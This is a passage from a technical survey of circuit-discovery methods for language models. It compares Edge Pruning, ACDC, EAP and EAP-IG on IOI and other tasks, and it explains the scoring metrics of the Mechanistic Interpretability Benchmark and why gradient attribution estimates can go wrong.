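The best-known result compares circuit sizes on 30-template IOI. Edge Pruning's circuit at 98.8% sparsity was as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8% and performed the task equally well. Edge Pruning's circuit had roughly 390 edges and ACDC's had 1,040, a ratio that Bhaskar and colleagues give as 2.65. Equal scores do not show that either circuit is good. In a separate run at 96.6% sparsity, ACDC had a divergence of 0.92, compared with 0.25 for Edge Pruning and 3.47 for EAP, so the ACDC circuit in the size comparison may have been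 a poor copy of the model.

At high sparsities on this task, ACDC's divergence rose above 0.69, which Bhaskar and colleagues describe as worse than choosing randomly between the two names. That number is log 2, the divergence when the model is certain of the right name and the circuit gives each name a probability of one half. GPT-2 Small is less certain, so a random choice would give a lower divergence. For example, if the model gives "Mary" 0.8, "John" 0.1 and everything else 0.1, a circuit that splits the 0.9 evenly between the two names has a divergence of only 0.31. A circuit with a divergence below 0.69 may therefore still be unable to tell the names apart, and one above 0.69 may favour the right name but give too much probability to unrelated words.

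On the Greater-Than task, the methods behind Edge Pruning ranked in a different order. EAP did better than ACDC at high sparsity, and still did reasonably well at 99.5% sparsity, or about 160 edges.

Bhaskar and colleagues also measured how often the circuit and the model made the same prediction on IOI and pronouns, and how similarly the two ranked the hundred possible years on greater-than. Edge Pruning was the most faithful method on all four tasks by these measures. They also replaced the usual probability difference for greater-than, because a circuit can score well on it by always predicting 99. The replacement counts only the ten years on either side of the start year, and Edge Pruning still came first.

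Only very small circuits are easy to draw and read, and these perform noticeably worse. Edge Pruning's smallest published greater-than circuit has about 75 edges (99.77% sparsity) and a divergence of 0.40. The smallest pronoun circuit has about 68 edges, a divergence of 0.49 and an accuracy of 55%.

A circuit can also match the model's output even though its edges differ in importance from the same edges in the full model. To test for this, Bhaskar and colleagues took one Edge Pruning circuit per task and removed each edge once from the circuit and once from the full model. Edges that mattered to the model always mattered to the circuit. Removing some other edges disturbed the circuit slightly but left the model unaffected, possibly because the model has backup paths that the circuit lacks. Bhaskar and colleagues advise checking any finding about a circuit on the full model.

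The choice of baselines limits the conclusions. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test EAP-IG, and they describe the paper that introduced it as concurrent work. EAP-IG would probably have narrowed Edge Pruning's lead on greater-than, where it is about 0.1 more faithful than EAP at small circuit sizes. It might have made little difference on IOI, since EAP and EAP-IG level off at the same point when both use the logit difference. Bhaskar and colleagues also left out subnetwork probing, saying it did much worse than ACDC in Conmy and colleagues' tests, although the two performed similarly in those tests with the KL divergence and corrupted values.

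### Later re-runs

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) reran EAP and Edge Pruning as baselines for their own node pruning method. That method learns masks over whole blocks, attention heads, MLPs and single neurons, but not edges, so they converted its circuits into equivalent numbers of edges for the comparison. The tasks were IOI with 30 templates, greater-than with five templates, and pronouns, but a problem with the library code prevented them from running Edge Pruning on pronouns. The task score in the table is the logit difference for IOI and pronouns, and for greater-than it is a probability difference that excludes years close to the start year.

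| Task | Method | Sparsity | KL divergence | Task score | Full model's task score | Heads kept, of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | EAP | 96.74% | 2.447 | −0.181 | 3.179 | 116 |
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 96.16% | 0.360 | 3.210 | 3.179 | 41 |
| IOI | Node pruning | 96.74% | 0.600 | 3.203 | 3.179 | 21 |
| Greater-than | EAP | 95.95% | 0.086 | 0.374 | 0.371 | 113 |
| Greater-than | Edge Pruning | 96.69% | 0.039 | 0.389 | 0.371 | 74 |
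| Greater-than | Node pruning | 95.95% | 0.006 | 0.391 | 0.371 | 28 |
| Pronouns | EAP | 93.74% | 0.148 | 2.564 | 2.620 | 106 |
| Pronouns | Node pruning | 93.74% | 0.490 | 2.615 | 2.620 | 37 |

Edge Pruning is more faithful than EAP on both tasks where Haider and colleagues tested the two methods. On greater-than, its circuit has about 18% fewer edges than EAP's. On IOI it has about 18% more, but the extra edges can hardly explain why its divergence is 0.36 and EAP's is 2.45. EAP's IOI circuit scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average, even though it keeps more than a thousand edges.

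The circuits also differ in how many heads they involve: EAP's IOI circuit spreads its edges over 116 heads, while Edge Pruning's has slightly more edges but only 41 heads. Someone working out what each head does would have much less to study in Edge Pruning's circuit, a difference that edge counts alone don't show.

Node pruning has the lowest divergence on greater-than, but Edge Pruning has a lower one on IOI, and EAP does on pronouns. Haider and colleagues say that node pruning is not directly comparable with the edge methods. It can remove neurons inside a head or MLP, which the sparsity column does not count, but it cannot remove a connection between two components it keeps.

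None of these studies compares ACDC with EAP-IG. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) does, while testing a policy trained by reinforcement learning to remove edges. It defines faithfulness as 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the empty circuit's. For each task, Khadka ran ACDC with three thresholds and EAP-IG with greedy selection from its 3,000 highest-scoring edges, then took each method's smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. The table gives the number of edges in these circuits, with separate results for EAP-IG scores based on the logit difference and on the KL divergence. Khadka ran all the tasks, including docstring, on GPT-2 Small.

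| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG, logit difference | EAP-IG, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | Over 3,000 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 700 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 100 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Over 3,000 | Over 3,000 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
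| Country–capital | Not reached | Over 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

ACDC has the smaller circuit on eight of the ten tasks. On greater-than, pronouns and acronyms, the difference is too small to mean much. EAP-IG's sizes are all round numbers, so its smallest sufficient circuits may be smaller than the table shows. For pronouns, EAP-IG's 100-edge circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.98, while ACDC's 67-edge circuit reaches 0.94. On IOI, docstring, subject–verb agreement, multiple choice and the syllogisms, ACDC's circuits have from about a quarter to less than a thirtieth as many edges as EAP-IG's, which rounding can't explain.

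Some of ACDC's advantage may come from how it was tested. ACDC uses KL divergence to decide whether to remove each edge, and KL divergence also determines the final score. Each task had only 20 prompt pairs, and Khadka describes no separate test set, so ACDC could fit its circuit to the prompts used to score it. On country–capital, ACDC's best circuit had a faithfulness of 0.72. Khadka counts this as a failure of the method, but a threshold below 0.001, the lowest tested, would keep more edges and might raise faithfulness to 0.9.

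The learned policy's circuits are larger than ACDC's on every task where ACDC reached 0.9, but they help test EAP-IG's ranking because the policy chooses from the same 3,000 edges. On nine of the ten tasks, the policy's circuit was at least as faithful as a circuit of the same number of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept scored too low to be in the top-scoring circuit, and deleting them reduced faithfulness on nine tasks. EAP-IG therefore seems to find good candidate edges but rank them less well.

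### Do simple templates favour ACDC and EAP?

To explain their results, Bhaskar and colleagues tentatively suggest that ACDC's local tests and EAP's linear estimates are good enough when a task has one template or only two possible answers. Edge Pruning's joint optimisation would then help on tasks with more varied prompts or answers.

Their two versions of IOI provide the best evidence for this, because they use the same model and task but different numbers of templates, 1 and 30. The later study's results are also consistent with this. On Khadka's simple IOI prompts, ACDC found a faithful circuit with 211 edges, although it had failed at that sparsity on 30 templates. However, ACDC may also have done better on Khadka's prompts because it did not have to generalise to new ones.

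A larger set of answers doesn't seem to be the problem. Greater-than has a hundred possible answers, yet EAP still performed well at 99.5% sparsity, and in Haider and colleagues' re-run its circuit almost exactly matched the model's task score. Gradient estimates can also be poor on simple prompts. Capital–country uses short prompts that all have the same form, and EAP was at least 0.2 less faithful than EAP-IG at every size. On Khadka's simple syllogism, which ends "Statement B is" and has "true" as the right answer, ACDC needed 108 edges to reach 0.9, while EAP-IG failed to reach it with 3,000.

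ACDC and EAP can also struggle with many templates, for different reasons. EAP averages signed scores over the prompts, so an edge that raises the score by 0.5 in half the templates and lowers it by 0.5 in the others would average 0 and be left out of the circuit. ACDC averages the KL divergence, so such effects don't cancel, but an edge that matters in only a few templates can look unimportant. If removing an edge adds 0.1 to the divergence in 2 of 30 templates, the average rises by less than 0.007, so ACDC with a threshold of 0.01 would remove that edge and any number of others like it. Edge Pruning's loss is also an average, but it includes the combined damage from all the edges removed.

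Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison can't separate these effects from a change in the amount of data, because the search used 50 prompts for the single template and 200 for the 30 templates. Adding templates gradually while keeping the number of prompts fixed would show whether variety is what hurts ACDC and EAP. Scoring EAP by the average absolute effect per prompt would show how much of its loss comes from cancellation.

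## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its 2025 shared task

Elimadi's crossing curves showed that which method scores best can depend on circuit size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues scores each method over a range of sizes, so no single size has to be chosen. It also extends the comparison from GPT-2 Small to models of up to 8 billion parameters and to some tasks that had no well-known circuit.

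### From a faithfulness curve to a score

For each method, Mueller and colleagues build ten circuits, which keep at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. They calculate each circuit's faithfulness as a ratio, with the empty-circuit term. The task score is the logit difference between the right answer to the clean prompt and the right answer to the corrupted one. Two integrals then summarise the curve:

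CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1,

where f(C_k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it has no fixed maximum. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best.

With only ten points, the integrals have to be approximated, and Mueller and colleagues use the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The strip between 20% and 50%, for example, has a width of 0.3 and a height equal to the average of the two values. Adding up all the strips gives each circuit a fixed weight in the final score. The table applies these weights to a made-up curve:

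| Edges kept | Weight | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum of the third column is the CPR, 1.04, and the weighted sum of the last column is the CMD, 0.12. Two-thirds of the CMD comes from the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges, which overshoot slightly. The five smallest circuits hardly work, but they add only 0.024 to it.

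The scores therefore depend mostly on large circuits. A method whose circuits were useless with up to 2% of the edges and perfect from 5% onwards would have a CMD of 0.034, which rounds to 0.03. In GPT-2 Small, 2% is about 650 edges, so this method would get an excellent score despite failing over the whole range that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* aimed for. Random rankings score close to a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 on most tasks, which are the values a method would get if every circuit short of the full graph had a faithfulness of 0.

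The same percentage also corresponds to very different numbers of edges in different models. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives about 1.6 million edges by the counting rule used earlier for GPT-2 Small. The smallest circuit on the curve has about 32 edges in GPT-2 Small and about 1,600 in Llama.

CPR and CMD usually describe different circuits, even for the same method. Mueller and colleagues rank edges by absolute score for CMD, but for CPR they keep the edges with the highest signed scores, which leaves out components that work against the right answer. Circuits selected for CPR can greatly outperform the model. For Gemma-2 on IOI, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20. The corrupted prompts swap the two names, so the empty circuit should prefer the wrong name about as strongly as the model prefers the right one. If so, a faithfulness of 3.2 means a logit difference about 5.4 times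 the model's.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding components with negative effects. These components have high absolute scores, so they are included in the circuit, where they lower its faithfulness. This is a reasonable criticism of using CMD to evaluate edge scores. The penalty is still appropriate for evaluating the circuit, because a circuit with most of the model's negative components and few of its positive ones does not behave like the model. The problem lies at least partly in the rule that turns scores into circuits, which one of the shared-task teams later tried to improve.

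### EAP, EAP-IG and UGS on four models

The benchmark uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and school science questions from the easy and harder sets of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The IOI prompts come from 43 templates, and the training and test sets share no templates or names, so a circuit can't score well by fitting particular wordings.

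These are the CMD scores from the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, with corrupted values on the removed edges:

| Task and model | Random | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | UGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
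| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | – |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | – |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | – |
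| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs, the version that blends the prompt's embeddings, performs best on average. Its average over the eleven rows is 0.068, slightly better than 0.075 for EAP and 0.095 for EAP-IG on activations. It beats EAP in four rows, loses in three and ties in four. Without the row for IOI on Qwen-2.5, where EAP scores 0.15 and EAP-IG on inputs scores 0.02, EAP would have the lower average.

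Results on a separate private test set favor EAP-IG somewhat more strongly. Its average is again 0.068, while EAP's rises to 0.092, and EAP-IG still has the better average without the Qwen-2.5 row. Half of EAP's increase comes from the easy ARC questions on Llama-3.1, where its CMD rises from 0.11 to 0.20. Each test set contains 1,188 of these questions, so scores can differ by several hundredths even between large test sets.

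On CPR, EAP-IG on inputs scores higher than EAP in all eleven rows, averaging 1.56 against 0.93. The largest relative gap is again on Qwen-2.5's IOI prompts, where the scores are 1.63 and 0.26. EAP-IG's advantage is therefore much clearer when the goal is to find the components that help the model do the task than when the goal is to match the model's behaviour.

On GPT-2's IOI prompts, EAP and EAP-IG both have a CMD of 0.03. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* likewise found that the two methods levelled off together on this task. But CMD's weights make it almost insensitive to differences among small circuits, so the tie is weak evidence about circuits of a few hundred edges.

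The test removes edges by inserting corrupted values, which also gives an advantage to methods that score edges the same way. Mueller and colleagues tried EAP with mean values instead of corrupted ones, and with "optimal" values, which they trained to do as little damage as possible. On GPT-2's IOI prompts, these versions scored 0.29 and 0.30, ten times EAP's usual 0.03. On Gemma-2, the gap between the mean version and the usual one was large for the easy ARC questions (0.22 against 0.04) but small for the harder ones (0.20 against 0.18).

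### Exact patching on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5

On the IOI task, exact edge patching has the best CMD (0.02) and CPR (2.30) for GPT-2, but its CMD for Qwen-2.5 is 0.49. Small circuits alone can't account for this much error. If every circuit's faithfulness is within 1 of perfect, the weights CMD gives to different circuit sizes imply that the circuit with half of Qwen's edges is still at least 0.35 away.

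Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which may have made its rankings noisier. It also measures each edge's effect separately, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are removed at once.

The second explanation is true but doesn't explain the difference between 0.49 and 0.15, because EAP also scores edges separately and does much better on Qwen-2.5. Running EAP on the same reduced set of examples would show how much of the difference comes from sample size. A result from the shared task suggests that sample size may not explain all of it. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) submitted Isolating Path Effects, a method that measures the effect of a complete path from the input to the output by replacing the messages along it. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2's IOI prompts but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5's, almost the same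 pattern as exact edge patching. Direct measurements of single edges or paths may be a worse guide to Qwen's circuit than gradients are, though two methods on one model are too few to establish this.

### UGS in place of Edge Pruning

UGS, or uniform gradient sampling, is the only method in the table that learns a mask. Li and Janson (2024) designed it, and like Edge Pruning it adjusts the masks of all edges together by gradient descent. Each edge has a value θ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the edge belongs to the circuit. At each training step, the program draws the edge's mask at random:

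- With probability θ(1 − θ), the mask is a random number between 0 and 1.
- Otherwise it is exactly 0 or exactly 1, with odds that make the average over all draws equal to θ.

An edge with θ = 0.5 therefore gets a mask of 0 in 37.5% of draws, a mask of 1 in 37.5% and an intermediate value in 25%. At θ = 0.9, it gets a 0 in 5.5% of draws, a 1 in 85.5% and an intermediate value in 9%. Training minimizes the sum of the masked model's KL divergence from the full model and a weighted penalty for keeping edges. Mueller and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.001 after trying six values on validation data. The final θ values are the edge scores.

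UGS matches the gradient methods on IOI but has a CMD of 0.20 on Qwen-2.5's multiple-choice questions, against 0.08 for EAP-IG on inputs. That task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few to train a mask over every edge. Still, UGS has the highest CPR of any method on the same task, at 1.17, just above EAP-IG's 1.16.

These results are only indirect evidence of how well Edge Pruning would do. With Edge Pruning, a researcher can train a separate mask for each point on the curve, whereas UGS was trained once and used the same ranking for all sizes. Nine separately trained masks might do better than UGS, especially at the small sizes, which have little effect on CMD.

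Of the four methods, the published baselines directly compare only EAP and EAP-IG. The table omits ACDC and Edge Pruning, although the submission format would allow both, since the leaderboard accepts nine separate circuits as an alternative to a ranking.

The benchmark's tasks do not include greater-than, docstring or the Tracr programs. GPT-2 Small answers 92% of the IOI prompts correctly but no more than 10% of the examples in any other task, so Mueller and colleagues score its circuits only on IOI. Only one of the eleven rows, GPT-2 Small on IOI, therefore overlaps with the earlier studies, and every edge method using corrupted values scores 0.02 or 0.03 there.

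### The shared task: starting Edge Pruning from EAP-IG

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing language models, used the benchmark for an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One entry added Edge Pruning to the benchmark, using EAP-IG scores as its starting point.

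Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of combining methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Their sequential ensemble calculates EAP-IG scores and ranks the edges within each layer by absolute score. It converts the ranks into starting probabilities for Edge Pruning's masks, so high-ranking edges are likely to be present when training starts. A low-ranking edge starts with a low probability, but training can still restore it, unlike an edge that EAP has filtered out.

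Edge Pruning then trains for 1,000 steps, a third of the number in Bhaskar and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. Its masks are never negative, so they don't distinguish edges that support the right answer from edges that work against it. To give each edge a sign, the team either reused the sign from EAP-IG or calculated the gradient of a score with respect to the mask, and used validation data to choose between the two.

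The parallel ensemble simply averages the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. The hybrid averages those three with the scores from the sequential ensemble. Mondorf and colleagues ran them on three combinations of task and model, with these results on the private test set:

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
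|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Sequential | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Parallel | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The CMD baseline used here is Mueller and colleagues' private-set row for EAP-IG on inputs. Mondorf and colleagues print lower values under that name (0.02, 0.01 and 0.05), which match the benchmark's row for EAP-IG on activations. The sequential ensemble looks slightly worse on CMD than their printed baseline, but about equal to the inputs baseline used here.

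The sequential ensemble raises average CPR by 0.16, but all of this gain comes from GPT-2. Scores on Qwen-2.5 barely change overall, and Qwen-2.5's multiple-choice CPR on the public test set falls from 1.16 to 0.99. The improvement in CPR is odd because Edge Pruning trains circuits to match the model, which is closer to what CMD measures. The tuning may explain this, since Mondorf and colleagues chose settings that minimised CMD minus CPR. On GPT-2's IOI prompts, CMD could fall by at most about 0.03, while CPR could rise by half a point.

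They also don't report running Edge Pruning from its usual starting point, so their results don't show whether EAP-IG's scores made Edge Pruning faster or better, or whether it would have reached the same CPR without them. The hybrid has the best overall results of the three ensembles. The clearest gain in faithfulness is on the multiple-choice task, where the hybrid halves CMD. The private test set for that task has only 50 questions, but the hybrid gets the same score, 0.04, on the public one.

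### Selecting edges more carefully

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how a circuit is built from them. They first checked how stable the scores are by scoring every edge on ten bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the training set and equal to it in size. For GPT-2 on IOI prompts, 9.1% of the edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others.

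Their filter keeps an edge only if a 95% confidence interval around its average score lies beyond a threshold. The interval is calculated as the average plus or minus 1.96 × σ/√10, where σ is the standard deviation over the ten bootstrap samples. But σ already estimates the uncertainty of the score, so dividing by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow and the filter less strict than a true 95% interval would make it. With an average of 0.10 and a σ of 0.10, the team's formula gives an interval of 0.04 to 0.16, while the usual interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.30 and includes zero.

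A second change reserves a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and selects the remaining edges by the absolute value of their scores. This addresses the problem with negative components in CMD.

The third replaces greedy search with integer linear programming, which looks for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. In the earlier example with heads A and B, suppose the edge from A to the output scores 0.3 instead of 0.2. Greedy search still starts with the 0.5 edge from B and ends with a path that scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The integer program finds the path through A, which scores 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2.

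Nikankin and colleagues chose a different combination for each measure and compared it with greedy selection on the public test sets:

| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, integer program with positive share | CPR, greedy | CPR, integer program with bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.490 | 2.506 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.266 | 2.509 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.616 | 5.452 |
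| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.061 | 1.093 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.877 | 1.915 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.910 | 1.892 |

The new selection scores better in four of the six rows on each measure, but its largest improvement in CMD is 0.0026, which is too small for the private test set to detect. The only substantial gain is in CPR for Qwen-2.5 on the IOI prompts. The effects of bootstrapping are also very uneven. On validation data, it lowered Gemma-2's CMD on IOI from 0.056 to 0.035 but raised Qwen-2.5's from 0.025 to 0.285.

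The most informative result is that the integer program's circuits were hardly more faithful than those from greedy search, even though it was much better at maximising the total score. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the scores themselves are the weak point. This fits the earlier toy model with redundant edges, where an exact search for the highest total would pick the same poor pair. The integer program also scales poorly with the number of edges.

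### Standings and later use

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner: Nikankin and colleagues' entry had especially strong CMD scores, and the hybrid ensemble had the strongest CPR. These comparisons need care because the organisers label their whole results table as private-set scores, but its baseline rows equal the benchmark's public-set figures. Nikankin and colleagues' CMD is within 0.01 of the private-set baseline for EAP-IG on inputs on eight of the nine combinations they entered. On the ninth, multiple choice on Llama-3.1, their CMD is 0.45 and the baseline's is 0.14. Their private-set CPR for GPT-2 on the IOI prompts is 1.89, the same as the baseline.

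The organisers did not compare running times, so a small gain may have required much more computation. Exact patching reaches a CPR of 2.39 on GPT-2's private IOI prompts, almost as high as the hybrid's 2.43.

The leaderboard stayed open after the workshop, but researchers also use the published baselines without submitting to it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which changes how gradients pass backwards through the model, on the benchmark's five Llama-3.1 tasks. RelP has the best CMD on three and the second-best on the other two. Its scores are averages over three runs, while the other methods' scores come from the original benchmark paper, so small differences may reflect the set-up as much as the method.

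## Gradient scores checked against exact patching

EAP's score for an edge estimates the effect that activation patching would measure, so researchers can check it by patching the edge. Syed and colleagues did this for the docstring task, where the model was small enough to make patching every edge practical. The estimates were poor, even though the same scores work well for recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

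### The docstring test

Syed and colleagues compared each edge's exact effect with its EAP score and fitted a straight line. The line accounts for 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). Its slope is 0.531, from which they conclude that EAP makes an edge look about twice as important as it is.

The slope doesn't fully support that conclusion. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02, and the exact effects vary about as much as the EAP scores. Swapping the axes would give a slope of 0.27/0.531, or 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that EAP makes edges look half as important as they are. If EAP simply doubled every effect, R² would be 1. The slope does show that high scores tend to be too high, since an EAP score that is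 higher by 1 goes with an exact effect only about 0.53 higher on average.

EAP clearly overestimates the effect of patching some edges. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the highest score and moved its activation gradually from the clean value to the corrupted one. The logit difference rose slightly and at a decreasing rate, so the curve was concave. EAP extends the steep slope at the clean end and therefore predicts a much larger rise. The other outliers they examined also had concave curves.

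The tangent at the start of a concave curve lies on or above the curve, so it overstates a rise in the score and understates a fall. The reported outliers are all overestimates, but patching an edge that helps with the task normally lowers the score. If that edge's curve is concave, EAP will underestimate its importance and may leave it out of the circuit.

### How inaccurate scores can still rank edges

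Building a circuit requires only a ranking, and a ranking can survive large errors. Here is a made-up example with six edges:

| Edge | Exact effect | EAP score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| F | 0.00 | 0.02 |

R² is low (0.26, almost the same as on docstring), mainly because EAP more than doubles the effect of C and halves the effects of A and B. But A, B and C are the top three edges in both columns, so if they are the circuit, EAP's AUC is 1. The docstring graph probably has a similar structure, since only 37 of its 1,377 edges belong to the hand-found circuit. EAP can do well there if it separates the few edges with large effects from the many with almost none, even if it ranks the large ones in the wrong order.

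A gradient score can differ from an edge's exact effect and still be at least as useful for finding the circuit. In the benchmark, EAP produced more faithful circuits on Qwen-2.5 than exact patching of single edges did.

Overestimates and underestimates also have different consequences. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied attribution patching on whole components, such as the output of one attention head at one position in the prompt. They patch components exactly, in descending order of estimated effect. An overestimate adds one unnecessary forward pass, but an underestimate can put an important component so far down the list that they never patch it. They therefore focused on false negatives.

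### When the slope at the clean run misleads

**Saturation** occurs when a further increase in an activation no longer changes the output. Suppose that

y = min(a, 1),

where a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a lowers y from 1 to 0, so the exact effect has a size of 1. Near a = 2 the output is flat, so the slope is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of 0. Five-step integrated gradients measure the slope at a = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.4. Multiplying by the change of 2 in the activation gives 0.8.

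Attention heads have a smooth version of the same problem. A head compares a query with the keys at all earlier positions and applies a softmax to get attention weights. If only one key changes, its weight is σ(s), where s is the query–key match relative to the competing positions. If s is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so a first-order estimate gives a drop of 0.02, about 45 times too small. The estimate can also be too large. If s rises from 0 to 6, the weight rises by 0.50, but the slope at 0 gives a rise of 1.5, which would make the weight 2, above the maximum possible value of 1.

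Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B. Attribution patching ranked many important components far too low, often queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights considerably. EAP can make the same error. In the graph of GPT-2 Small, 20,880 of the 32,491 edges, or nearly two-thirds, lead into a query or a key.

Curvature can distort a score even where the slope is far from 0. If patching changes the output by 2x − x² as x goes from 0 (clean) to 1 (corrupted), the exact change is 1. The slope at x = 0 is 2, so EAP predicts a change of 2. Integrated gradients with five steps average slopes of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and so predict 1.2. Syed and colleagues found the same concave shape in their outliers.

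EAP can't use the KL divergence because its gradient is zero at the clean run. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and gives the right one a probability of 0.8. If a patch lowers that token's logit until its probability is 0.5, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.19. EAP estimates a rise of 0, while five-step integrated gradients estimate 0.15. Elimadi had the same problem when measuring how single features inside GPT-2 Small affect the KL divergence. A gradient estimate would have been zero for every feature, so Elimadi switched off each feature separately and measured the divergence directly.

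The table lists the four examples and gives all changes as absolute values. The calculations are based on the assumption that the activation moves evenly from its corrupted value to its clean value as the input is blended.

| Example | Exact change | EAP | EAP-IG, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation, min(a, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Attention weight, s from 6 to −2 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Curvature, 2x − x² | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
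| KL divergence | 0.19 | 0 | 0.15 |

EAP-IG is much closer than EAP in every row. Its remaining errors are all in the same direction as EAP's because its five points include the clean input but not the corrupted one. Taking the slopes at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% instead would give exactly 1 in the curvature example.

### Repairing attention and cancellation

AtP*, the improved method from Kramár and colleagues, fixes the attention problem by replacing the linear estimate of the softmax with an exact calculation. It computes the attention weights that would result from each patched query or key, and applies the gradient only from the weights onwards. If the task score in the earlier example rises by 2 for each unit of attention weight, ordinary attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.04, while the corrected version predicts a drop of 1.76. The estimate still treats everything after the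 attention weights as linear, so errors from later parts of the model remain.

For queries, the program combines the queries from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run. Keys are harder because one changed key affects the attention of every later position. Kramár and colleagues calculate all these changes with about as much computation as the model's normal attention takes. Together, the two corrections take less computation than two forward passes.

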